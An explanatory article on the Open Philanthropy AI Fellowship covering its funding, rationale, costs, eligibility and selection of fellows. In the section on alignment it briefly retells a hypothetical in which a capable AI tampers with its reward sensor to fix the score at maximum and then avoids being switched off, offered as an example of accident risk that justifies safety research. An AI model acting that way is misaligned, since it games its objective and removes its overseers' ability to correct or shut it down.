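# The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship: its founding in 2018, aims and design

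## What was the Open Phil AI Fellowship, and how did it begin?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded the doctoral studies of a small number of students in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data. It was meant for students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a focus of their research. The funder was a US grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, later Open Philanthropy and, since 2025, Coefficient Giving. It chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. The grant is dated May 2018 and was announced publicly in early June. Daniel Dewey, the program officer in charge of the organization's work on AI risk, examined the case for the grant as its grant investigator.

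Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, lists the cost of this first class as about $1,245,000 over five years. Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a broad mandate to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. It also wanted them to become a community, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

### The funder

Most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for people and projects worth funding, investigated them and recommended grants, which Good Ventures or sometimes another donor paid. This is why the grant page says Open Philanthropy "recommended" support for the seven fellows. The arrangement continued after the fellowship ended. A later call for proposals, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance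 and policy RFP*, still described Good Ventures as the organization's partner and added that more than 20 other philanthropists might also fund strong applications.

A recommendation was therefore an early step, followed by a grant agreement, a payment and a public write-up. At the start of 2017 this often took months. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it at the time, reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that the grants team had since halved the average time between a program officer's recommendation and payment.

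According to the same review, Open Philanthropy finished separating from GiveWell in 2017. GiveWell researches charities and recommends a short list to donors, and the two organizations had largely shared their operations staff. The first call for fellows went out the same year, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was still short of operations staff. A fellowship adds to their work because each fellow may bring a different university, a different fee schedule and sometimes a different currency.

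### Transformative AI, alignment and the focus area

Open Philanthropy divided most of its giving into focus areas, which were causes that had assigned staff and ongoing grants. The fellowship was part of the area called "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

The central term in that area was transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on the AI's effects and leaves open what it would have to be able to do. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, mentioned several possibilities: AI that automates science and technology, AI that can do roughly anything a human can, and AI that runs whole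 companies or parts of government. The timing was a guess. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 post setting out the plan for the area, gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years but thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. Open Philanthropy used a more demanding definition in a later version of the fellowship's program page, asking for systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". It also required this to hold even once the systems are much more capable than their designers across a broad range of tasks, which makes the problem hard.

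Karnofsky's 2016 post gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most "reward", a number it receives from its environment. If the environment is a video game and the reward is the score, the system learns to play well. A much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it can alter the sensor that reports the reward, fix the reading at the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its designers set, but almost certainly not in the way they wanted. Testing might never reveal this behavior, because a weaker system with less access to the world could not carry it out.

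Karnofsky called failures of this kind accident risks. The other main category was misuse, such as an authoritarian government or a terrorist group using transformative AI as a tool. Karnofsky also discussed the effects of automation on jobs and inequality, but expected Open Philanthropy to do less about them because he thought they would probably develop gradually, were less likely to be globally catastrophic, and already had somewhat more attention from others. A fellowship for machine-learning students relates mostly to accident risks, where the open questions are technical, although its broad mandate did not confine fellows to them.

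### A small item in a large budget

Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants in this focus area in 2017, according to Karnofsky, more than in any other. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare received about $20 million each. Three quarters of the $40 million was a single grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI alignment nonprofit), Berkeley AI Research, and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. The remaining grants totaled about $3.5 million.

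The 2018 class cost $1,245,000, about 3% of the 2017 total and about 4% of the OpenAI grant. Spread evenly over five years, that is roughly $250,000 a year. The comparison is loose because grants recommended in one year can pay for several years of work, but the fellowship would not be one of the area's big expenses under any reasonable adjustment.

Money may be the wrong measure, though. In the 2016 plan, Karnofsky described senior staff time as scarcer than funding, and choosing seven people from more than 180 takes a lot of time.

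In 2018, Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers, again with Dewey as investigator. These discretionary awards were separate from the fellowship.

### Where doctoral students' money comes from

Understanding the fellowship's design requires knowing the two common ways to cover a machine learning PhD student's tuition and living costs.

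Under one of them, a funder awards a professor a grant for a line of research, and the professor uses part of it to employ students on that research. Dewey said such a grant often covers some of the professor's time and much of the time of several students. The student's income then depends on the adviser's grant, and the student's topic partly depends on it too. A student who wants to work on a different question may first have to persuade the adviser or find other money.

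A fellowship, by contrast, supports a student chosen by the funder and is tied to that student's studies rather than to a professor's project. Dewey called fellowships a major source of funding for machine-learning PhD students, and large technology companies already ran such programs. Facebook (2018) received over 800 applications that year, the program's seventh, and named 17 fellows and 6 "emerging scholars". Microsoft Research's program required a nomination from the student's department chair and allowed at most three nominees per department and nine per university, according to Microsoft's *Class of 2018-19 PhD fellows to push frontiers of AI*.

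Until 2017, Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors. Its largest academic grants in AI had gone to Stuart Russell and co-investigators at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. The fellowship added direct support for students without replacing grants to professors, and both could reach the same laboratory. Percy Liang's Stanford group, for example, received one of the three technical grants of 2017, and Liang also advised one of the first seven fellows.

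### From the 2016 plan to the last class

Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. That year it co-funded a request for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Fellowships entered its written plans in 2016, in a post by Karnofsky that listed the kinds of grant Open Philanthropy expected to look for. One kind was "pipeline building", meaning programs "such as fellowships" that would produce more people with a deep knowledge of both machine learning and the potential risks. The list gave no budget or date for these programs.

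In his 2017 talk, Dewey said Open Philanthropy was hoping to offer a PhD fellowship "this fall". Since it had never done so before, he said, the details would be "experimental and iterative".

The first call for applications opened no later than 24 September 2017, when MIRI (2017) told readers of its newsletter that the Open Philanthropy Project was accepting applicants to an "AI Fellows Program", the fellowship's original name. The *EA Newsletter* (2017) gave a deadline of 3 November in its 10 October issue, so applicants had at least 40 days to apply. The grant followed about six months after the deadline, in May 2018.

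Four more classes followed, roughly one a year. In October 2021, Asya Bergal circulated a call, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The last class Open Philanthropy lists is from April 2022. The amounts below are the funder's estimates.

| Class | Fellows | Recommended total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
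| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |

Over its life, the program funded 40 fellows for about $8.7 million. The first class cost about $178,000 per fellow, compared with $291,000 for the second. This may be partly because some of the first fellows were already well into their degrees and had fewer years left to pay for. The 2022 figure is low at least partly because Open Philanthropy split the cost of some of those fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute.

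Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, three years after the last class, so the fellowship never ran under the new name.

### Three totals for one class

Sources give three different figures for the cost of supporting the seven fellows in the 2018 class over the same five years. The announcement and the University of Oxford's notice about one of its own students, *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, both give about $1.1 million. Good Ventures' entry for the grant, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, lists $1,135,000. The later version of Open Philanthropy's grant page lists $1,245,000, nearly 10% more than Good Ventures' figure.

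The first two figures agree, since $1,135,000 rounds to $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy calls the third an estimate, citing uncertainty about future tuition costs and currency exchange rates. For this class, tuition for the later years of the five-year awards was not yet known in 2018, and three of the seven fellows were studying outside the United States, two at Oxford and one at ETH Zurich, so some costs would be due in pounds and Swiss francs.

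The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy raised its estimate as the costs became clearer, while Good Ventures left the earlier number in place. Neither organization says this about 2018, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the entry for the following year's class, warns that the number "may be updated as costs are finalized". The 2021 class shows a similar mismatch. Good Ventures lists $1,300,000 for five fellows and Open Philanthropy lists $1,000,000 for four, which again looks like an older record beside a corrected one.

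The $1,245,000 figure is probably the best of the three because it is the latest. It is still a forecast, and the seven may have received more or less in the end.

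## Why did Open Philanthropy choose to fund PhD students?

In a brief review of AI risk, written around 2015, Karnofsky's organization listed questions for later. One was whether a philanthropist could help the relevant fields develop by supporting PhD, postdoctoral or fellowship programs, and what form of support would be best. Most of the answer came in Karnofsky's 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity and Dewey's 2017 talk. Karnofsky argued that AI risk deserved a large share of the organization's attention. Dewey argued that the way to work on it was to build a research field, and that doctoral students were a good bet even if time was short.

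### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged causes by how much was at stake, how few others were working on them, and whether useful work was possible. Karnofsky applied all three criteria to AI in the 2016 post.

On importance, Karnofsky held his 10% estimate for transformative AI within 20 years only "with moderate robustness", and gave at least 1% "with high robustness". He then reasoned in terms of expected value, multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability. If the work has only a 10% chance of mattering in that period, the stakes have to be more than ten times those of a rival cause to make up for it, or more than a hundred times at 1%. Karnofsky judged that the stakes were high enough to more than make up for the 10% probability.

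He chose 20 years because many of the philanthropic successes he had in mind took a very long time to produce results. For a funder, a 20-year window was already urgent. If he had seen no real chance of transformative AI in that window, he would still have kept the cause as a focus area, but with a lower priority.

Karnofsky's remarks on neglectedness are the most relevant to the fellowship. A few organizations worked on AI risk, and a large academic and corporate field worked on machine learning, but few people had substantial experience in both. Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to work on AI risk. He wanted the field's top researchers to play leading roles in thinking about the risks.

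There was some evidence that money could change this. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 request for proposals drew about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for the program at the time. Researchers apply for many grants, so the applications don't show how committed they were to the subject, but they do suggest that many would work on these problems if someone paid for it.

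Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. He came to think this argument was weaker in the scenario that concerned him most, where transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Conversations with researchers also persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on immediately, whatever the timeline.

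He also argued that even if the early research proved useless, supporting it could increase the number of people thinking about the risks, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds. This is the reasoning behind "pipeline building", the category in which he mentioned fellowships. Researchers whose funded project fails may still be able to work on later problems.

Karnofsky tested these views on AI researchers outside the organization's existing circle, and especially sought out critics. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations and got 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, but most had not spent much time on the question. A few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk, so the views he heard were probably somewhat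 more favorable than those of the field as a whole.

### From a cause to a field

Dewey asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent much of their careers thinking about it. In the other, there has been a profession devoted to it for some time, whose members know the subject well and criticize each other's work. He thought good outcomes were a lot more likely in the second world, so Open Philanthropy's basic plan was to make the relevant fields larger and better.

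Field building was also attractive for a practical reason, which is that a funder can track how a field grows and which grants seem to contribute to that growth. A funder gets very little feedback on its attempts to influence the long-term future, because nobody can run the future several times to see which intervention works.

Dewey was much more confident about building some fields than others. He said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to proceed on what he called strategic risks, which concern how governments and companies will react to advanced AI. The work required knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and he knew of no academic discipline whose members already had all three.

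Alignment was different because academic machine learning already contained people with the necessary skills. One topic Dewey cited was adversarial examples, which are images crafted to make an AI system give a wrong answer that no human would give. Dewey did not think they captured the whole alignment problem, but they are a simple case of a system failing to do what its operators want, and they were already a popular research topic. A funder could therefore look for capable people in existing departments and interest them in related problems. This probably explains why Open Philanthropy started with a fellowship in machine learning rather than in a field like international relations.

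Dewey called the remaining difficulty a puzzle of "chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where both can discuss which questions matter. Each is hard to get without the others. A student with an unusual topic needs a willing supervisor, a professor needs interested students, and workshops need both to organize them.

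A funder can avoid this problem by paying for all of them at once. By the time of the talk, Open Philanthropy had made its large grants to professors and held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees. The planned fellowship would add direct support for students. Karnofsky described the same combination in December, just after the application deadline. He said that grants to senior researchers would let them devote more of their laboratories to safety, while the fellowship would let junior researchers "base their careers around the idea of AI safety" (transcript, Open Philanthropy, *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017*, 2018).

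### Why students, if time was short?

A PhD takes about five years, which seems too slow for a problem that might soon become urgent. Timing was a serious concern for Open Philanthropy by 2017. Dewey said a major criterion for its work was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human can) arrived within about 20 years.

He argued that funding PhD students was among the best ways to prepare for that case too. They already had many of the necessary skills, so a funder could get them thinking about alignment straight away. Doctoral students in machine learning do research during their degrees, so useful work can start before the five years are over.

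Established researchers know more than students but have less time. Even Percy Liang, whom Open Philanthropy considered highly sympathetic to its aims, planned to spend only about 20% of his research time on the work it funded, whereas a student can spend most of a degree on one subject. Dewey also expected many of the best ideas to come from students, because they would start on these problems earlier in their careers and have more opportunity to explore different approaches.

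The argument applied whether or not alignment was hard. Dewey had met researchers who expected alignment problems to disappear in the ordinary course of making AI useful, and others who thought the field had no idea how to begin. If Open Philanthropy built a field and the problems turned out to be easy, he said, "that seems pretty good". This slightly understates the downside, since the money and the students' time would have had other uses. But that loss would be small compared with the harm of needing such a field and not having it.

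### Reaching students through their professors

The fellowship came after much larger academic grants. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016, nearly three quarters of it for Stuart Russell's new center at Berkeley and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms.

Open Philanthropy (2016) expected Russell's center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It was also studying how philanthropists had built fields in the past, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centers, though this is better evidence for funding centers than for funding fellowships.

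Open Philanthropy's reasoning for the Montreal grant, given in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), was closer to its reasoning for the fellowship. Many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory before moving elsewhere, so introducing safety research there could influence people across the field. But Bengio's group was already fairly well funded. He said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy recommended all of it. Two colleagues at McGill University, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, received the $200,000 a year they said they could use. There was little room to expand such support at the institute, whereas a fellowship could reach strong students at any university.

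Liang's grant also explicitly aimed to train researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists building a pipeline for younger researchers as the first goal, ahead of progress on technical problems. Open Philanthropy planned to consider how well the program had brought students into the field in deciding whether to renew the grant.

The two scholarships of 2018 paid for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. Open Philanthropy described the scholarships as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and ...". It did not define "value-aligned", but the term presumably described people who shared its concern about the long-term effects of AI.

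| Recipients | Recommended total | Period | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell's center | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of an academic center |
| Yoshua Bengio's group and McGill colleagues | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Safety research by professors and students |
| Percy Liang's laboratory | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Research by Liang and about three graduate students |
| Two scholarship holders | about $159,000 | 2 years | Degree and living costs |
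| 2018 fellowship class | about $1,245,000 | 5 years | Seven PhD students |

The fellowship cost much less per student than the Liang grant. It cost about $36,000 per student per year if all seven fellows drew five years of support, and somewhat more if some finished sooner, compared with about $111,000 for the Liang grant. However, the Liang grant also supported the professor's own research, and its students had a supervisor who was already working on the subject, which a fellow might not have.

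The scholarships cost about $40,000 per person per year, so they probably differed from the fellowship mainly in how Open Philanthropy chose people. The scholarships were discretionary. In the December 2017 transcript, Karnofsky said that about 10% of a program officer's grant money was usually discretionary, and that these grants went through a faster process in which the officer did not really need to make a case. If the scholarships went through that process, Dewey could support two promising people largely on his own judgment. The fellowship required an open competition, which took more work but could turn up people he had never heard of.

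### Does a bigger field mean less risk?

Dewey himself said it was "not a sure thing" that field growth was the right strategy. The size of a field is measurable, but Open Philanthropy wanted to lower the chance of catastrophe, and a larger field might not do that.

Counting the fellows would overstate how many people the fellowship added to machine learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), six of the first seven fellows were already doctoral students and the seventh was about to start at Berkeley. The fellowship could change what they worked on, whom they met or what they did after graduating, but these effects are harder to observe. Aditi Raghunathan, for example, was already in Liang's group and interested in making machine-learning systems provably reliable, so a count of safety researchers would include her whether or not the fellowship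 had changed anything.

Real growth can also go into the wrong research. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had reservations about parts of Bengio's plans, and they disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of his. If people who broadly agreed that the problem mattered could not agree on which projects were valuable, the number of researchers working on such projects is weak evidence of how much safer AI will be.

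Open Philanthropy's forecasting had the same limitation. When it funded Russell's center, it recorded a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field. A center could meet both conditions without reducing the risk at all, although one that met neither would probably not be doing much good.

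Field growth still seems like a reasonable way to compare training programs, but it is weak evidence that any of them is worth the money.

### Might the work be superfluous or futile?

Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that the whole effort might be "superfluous", because several well-funded AI laboratories and many researchers had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might cover every important angle themselves. A related worry in the 2015 review was that other people would do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand.

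This objection is stronger against early research than against early training. Results from 2018 may be obsolete by the time they matter, but the people who do the later work will need expertise, and some of them could be former fellows. The objection would be more serious if many other funders had started training the same students, but Dewey said in 2017 that few new funders had appeared over the previous year.

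Karnofsky also thought it might be "futile" to make plans about a distant and poorly understood technology. His general answer was hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's term for accepting many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. At the December 2017 event he gave the example of the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on improved crops, which many people credit with leading to the green revolution. He said it would be fine to try ten projects like that and have only one work.

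This is a good defense of a portfolio, but it makes individual programs hard to judge. If a funder expects most of its grants to fail, one failed class of fellows is very little evidence of whether the idea was sound.

He also worried that Open Philanthropy's thinking came from an "echo chamber", in which its closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced its view of the cause. A fellowship could help if it brought in people who disagreed, or make the problem worse if Open Philanthropy picked people who already shared its views.

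### The timelines, then and now

Dewey restated the 2016 estimate as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He used a fixed date so that the forecast would not always be 20 years away. A student who started a five-year PhD in 2018 would finish in 2023 and have 13 years to work before 2036.

Some current forecasts expect transformative AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such systems would very likely count as transformative. These forecasts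 could easily change again, since less than three months earlier, the forecaster who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

This is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, since he said "at least" 10% and argued for acting on the possibility. But if the new forecast is right, the value of the fellowship differs from one class to the next. A student who started in 2018 and took five years would have about four years after graduating to contribute before AI could replace the best human researchers. Fellows already partway through their degrees in 2018 would have longer. A student who started in 2022 would graduate in 2027, just as that happened, and would have to make most of their contribution while still a student.

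## Who could apply, what did fellows receive, and how were they chosen?

The fellowship's total value also depended on how far along a student was in the PhD. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy offered support only through the fifth year, so a student entering the second year could receive four years of support and one entering the fourth year could receive two.

The newsletter notices of the first call, in autumn 2017, give no funding amounts. The detailed terms come from the calls issued each autumn from 2019 to 2021, for the classes of 2020 to 2022. Some of these terms probably applied from the start, and the biographies of the first seven fellows support this for a few of them, but Open Philanthropy may have changed others.

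### Who could apply

The first call was for PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning. MIRI quoted Open Philanthropy's aim to "fully support a small group of the most promising PhD students", and the *EA Newsletter* advertised full funding.

The conditions were more explicit three years later. The UCSB GradPost, a news site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reprinted a call with an October 2020 deadline. The fellowship was open to full-time PhD students in any country working on any topic within AI.

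The 2018 class is consistent with most of this. Four of the fellows were at Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Three were in Britain and Switzerland, so the fellowship wasn't restricted to the United States, though this doesn't prove that students in every country could apply in 2018. Fellows didn't have to belong to a computer science department. Jon Gauthier was in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and Ruth Fong was in engineering science at Oxford.

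Incoming students could apply too. Michael Janner was still finishing a bachelor's degree at MIT when Open Philanthropy announced the class. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy explicitly invited current and incoming students and encouraged women and minorities to apply.

In the same call, Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding, if the program's mission and community appealed to them. It seems to have welcomed such students well before 2021. Chris Maddison, one of the 2018 fellows, was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind as well as an Oxford doctoral student. Lydia Liu, in the 2019 class, had received a Microsoft fellowship. Clare Lyle, in the 2020 class, was doing her doctorate at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, according to Open Philanthropy.

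It is unclear whether such students received the whole award on top of their other income. Some funders pay only enough to bring a student's income up to a set amount. In 2024, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which runs a PhD fellowship for research on cooperation involving AI systems, offered to top up existing stipends to a maximum of $40,000 a year.

Because Open Philanthropy accepted students at any stage, some of the money went to people who would have finished their PhDs anyway, but it also had more to judge applicants on. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute launched a PhD fellowship with the same stipend, research support and deadline, but according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), it was for people starting a PhD in 2022, not existing students. The institute would also pay short-listed candidates' application fees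 at up to five universities. This could help someone who had not yet secured a place or was still deciding whether to do a PhD.

### What fellows received

For the October 2019 deadline, Open Philanthropy offered a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year, according to Rutgers University's database of graduate funding. The amounts were the same in the 2020 and 2021 calls.

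The stipend was for living costs. The research support, at least in 2021, was for travel, equipment and other research expenses. A professor's grant might otherwise cover these expenses, so a fellow could go to a conference or buy hardware without depending on the adviser's budget.

Tuition and fees varied by university, so Open Philanthropy paid more for a fellow at an expensive university, even though that fellow had no more to live on. The cost per fellow is therefore a poor measure of how generous the award was.

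The rule on duration may have changed. In the 2020 call, support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. In 2021, Open Philanthropy offered up to five years of support "with the possibility of renewal for subsequent years". This could be a looser summary of the same rule, but Open Philanthropy described Adam Gleave, a fellow in the class of April 2022, as a fifth-year PhD candidate at Berkeley. Under the earlier rule, he would have received only a few months of support, hardly enough to justify applying. By then, Open Philanthropy probably expected to fund at least some students beyond their fifth year.

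It also allowed at least one fellow to start late. Cassidy Laidlaw, another Berkeley student in the 2022 class, deferred the fellowship until 2023.

### How many years did the 2018 money buy?

The $1,245,000 for the first class comes to about $178,000 for each of the seven fellows. Suppose the stipend and research support already totaled $50,000 a year in 2018, as they did in 2019. This is an assumption, since the figure comes from a later call. The money would then have bought at most

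$1,245,000 ÷ (7 × $50,000) ≈ 3.6 years per fellow,

with nothing left for tuition. Five years for all seven would have cost $1,750,000 before tuition, about $500,000 more than the whole grant.

The likely explanation is that the 2018 fellowship already ended support after the fifth year of the PhD, and six of the seven fellows had used some of those years. Janner, who had not started, could have received all five years of support, which matches the grant's five-year span. Aditi Raghunathan was in her second year at Stanford when Open Philanthropy announced the class, so she could have received three. Maddison had won a major research prize four years earlier and was probably closer to finishing.

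Tuition brings the average down further. The 2019 class allows a rough estimate of how much, if the $50,000 rate and the fifth-year limit applied to it too. Open Philanthropy identified one fellow as an incoming student, who could have drawn five years of support, and two as second-year students, who could have drawn three each. The other five had already started and could have drawn at most four each. That makes at most 31 years of support, or $1,550,000 at $50,000 a year. The remaining $775,000 of the class's $2,325,000 would have covered tuition and fees, at least $25,000 per year of support. If the 2018 fellows also cost $75,000 a year, their grant would have paid for about 2.4 years each.

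This is only a rough guide because the two classes were at different universities and the yearly rate may have been lower in 2018. The two separate scholarships that Open Philanthropy recommended that year cost about $40,000 per person per year, including tuition. At that rate, the fellowship money would have lasted about four and a half years per fellow. So the total fits a fifth-year limit but doesn't prove there was one.

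### What the four criteria could mean in practice

Open Philanthropy said it chose the 2018 fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and wish to put AI's long-term effects at the center of their research. It did not define these qualities or say how much each one counted.

Academic excellence is the easiest to judge, from grades, publications, prizes and letters. Maddison and Noam Brown, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had both won best-paper awards at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Fong had been a Rhodes Scholar. Janner had no record as a doctoral student, so the decision presumably relied on his undergraduate research and his professors' opinions of him.

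Grades are some evidence of technical knowledge, but papers and working systems are better, because a student can have an excellent record in a neighboring subject and know little about machine learning. Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Maddison was a founding member of AlphaGo, DeepMind's project to build a program that plays the board game Go.

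Careful reasoning is hard to judge from a list of achievements. A reviewer would have to watch an applicant work through an uncertain question, in writing or in conversation, and see whether the applicant notices the weak steps in their own argument. Careful reasoning mattered more in this program than in most because fellows would decide for themselves what was worth working on.

The 2020 call for applications listed academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in "increasing the probability of positive outcomes from transformative AI", but not careful reasoning. Yet when Open Philanthropy announced the fellows, it again cited careful reasoning in explaining its choices. Unless the application form mentioned it, applicants that year may not have known that it counted.

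An interest in AI's long-term impacts was the criterion that most distinguished this fellowship from those of the technology companies, and the easiest to fake. An applicant who wanted $50,000 a year and free tuition had a good reason to express concern about transformative AI. Previous work on the subject would have been more convincing than a statement of interest, but requiring it would have excluded the students Open Philanthropy most wanted to bring into the field, capable people who had not worked on these problems before.

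Open Philanthropy apparently did not insist on this in 2018. None of the seven biographies it published mentions the long-term impacts of AI, so the evidence of interest must have come from elsewhere in the applications. Fong's comments after the award suggest that Open Philanthropy also interpreted the criterion broadly. She told the University of Oxford that she wanted to make neural networks easier for people to understand, and to reduce AI's risks by encouraging diversity among the people who develop it. Her example of a failure was an AI system reflecting human biases, a problem in existing systems as well as future ones.

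### From application to award

Applications closed in late October or early November in every year with a known deadline, and Open Philanthropy made awards the following April or May. Applicants sometimes had little notice. Open Philanthropy (2019) mentioned the fellowship in its quarterly email on 10 October, 15 days before that year's deadline. The same email advertised separate funding for people preparing for AI policy careers, who would not normally have qualified for a machine-learning fellowship.

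In 2021, students had to apply by Friday 29 October, and their letters of recommendation were due a week later. So a student who heard about the program late could apply without needing a professor to write a letter overnight, and reviewers could start reading applications before the letters arrived.

Little else about the process is public. When it announced the classes, Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewers, explain how they scored applications, or say how many finalists there were or whether they interviewed anyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 call gives more detail about its own process. Applicants submit a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and answers to a few short questions. The foundation's staff, with outside researchers where necessary, first screen the applications and then review the remaining ones in full.

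Dewey was the grant investigator for the 2018, 2019 and 2021 classes. Catherine Olsson joined him for the 2020 class, when the number of applications more than doubled. In December 2017, a month after the first deadline, Karnofsky told donors that he and Tuna had final approval over Open Philanthropy's grants but deliberately deferred to program officers on many of them, so Dewey's judgment probably mattered a great deal.

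Karnofsky also said, in the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, that the case for a grant often depends on how good the people involved are, and that program officers can often judge this best by knowing everyone in the field and hearing what they say about each other. He was talking about grants in general, and his example came from criminal justice reform. If Dewey chose fellows in a similar way, a letter from a professor he knew would have counted for more than an equally warm letter from a stranger.

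The results are compatible with this. The 30 fellows in the first four classes were at just eight universities, and 17 were at Stanford or Berkeley. By 2020, one fellow, Maddison, was co-supervising another, Dami Choi, at the University of Toronto. But strong machine-learning students are also concentrated at a few universities, and it's impossible to separate the two explanations without knowing where the unsuccessful applicants studied. The 2022 class was somewhat more varied, with fellows at Cambridge and at EPFL in Lausanne.

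### Applicants, fellows and costs

The figures in the table come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages. Most of the acceptance rates are upper limits because Open Philanthropy reported "more than" a certain number of applicants.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Recommended total | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
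| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The first class was selective, though less so than Facebook's fellowship of the same year, which took about 2% of applicants. By 2021, Open Philanthropy's fellowship was harder to get than Facebook's had been in that first year. The class shrank by more than half in 2021 even though slightly more people applied, so Open Philanthropy was probably not trying to fill a fixed number of places.

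The 2021 row is uncertain because Good Ventures' website lists five fellows. Using the figures Open Philanthropy gave on that website, the acceptance rate would be 1.3% and the cost $260,000 per fellow. The total is $300,000 higher than in the table, roughly the cost of supporting one new student for five years. Open Philanthropy's own page still has five biographies. Perhaps one fellow gave up the award after the announcement, and Open Philanthropy corrected the total but left the biography in place.

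The 2022 cost per fellow is misleadingly low because the Future of Life Institute shared the cost of five of the eleven fellows. Counting each of those five as half a fellow gives 8.5 fellows at about $216,000 each, which is close to the 2020 figure.

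## Why were fellows left free to choose their research, and was that wise?

When choosing fellows, Open Philanthropy looked for an interest in the long-term effects of AI, but it did not tell them what to work on. In its 2018 announcement, it asked them to think through which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from progress in AI.

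This mandate covers more than research. A fellow who decided it was most useful to organize a workshop, or to take a different job after the PhD, would still be following it. The mandate also doesn't mention alignment or safety. In the 2020 call, published as UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), Open Philanthropy changed "research" to "AI and ML research", but that hardly restricts a machine-learning student.

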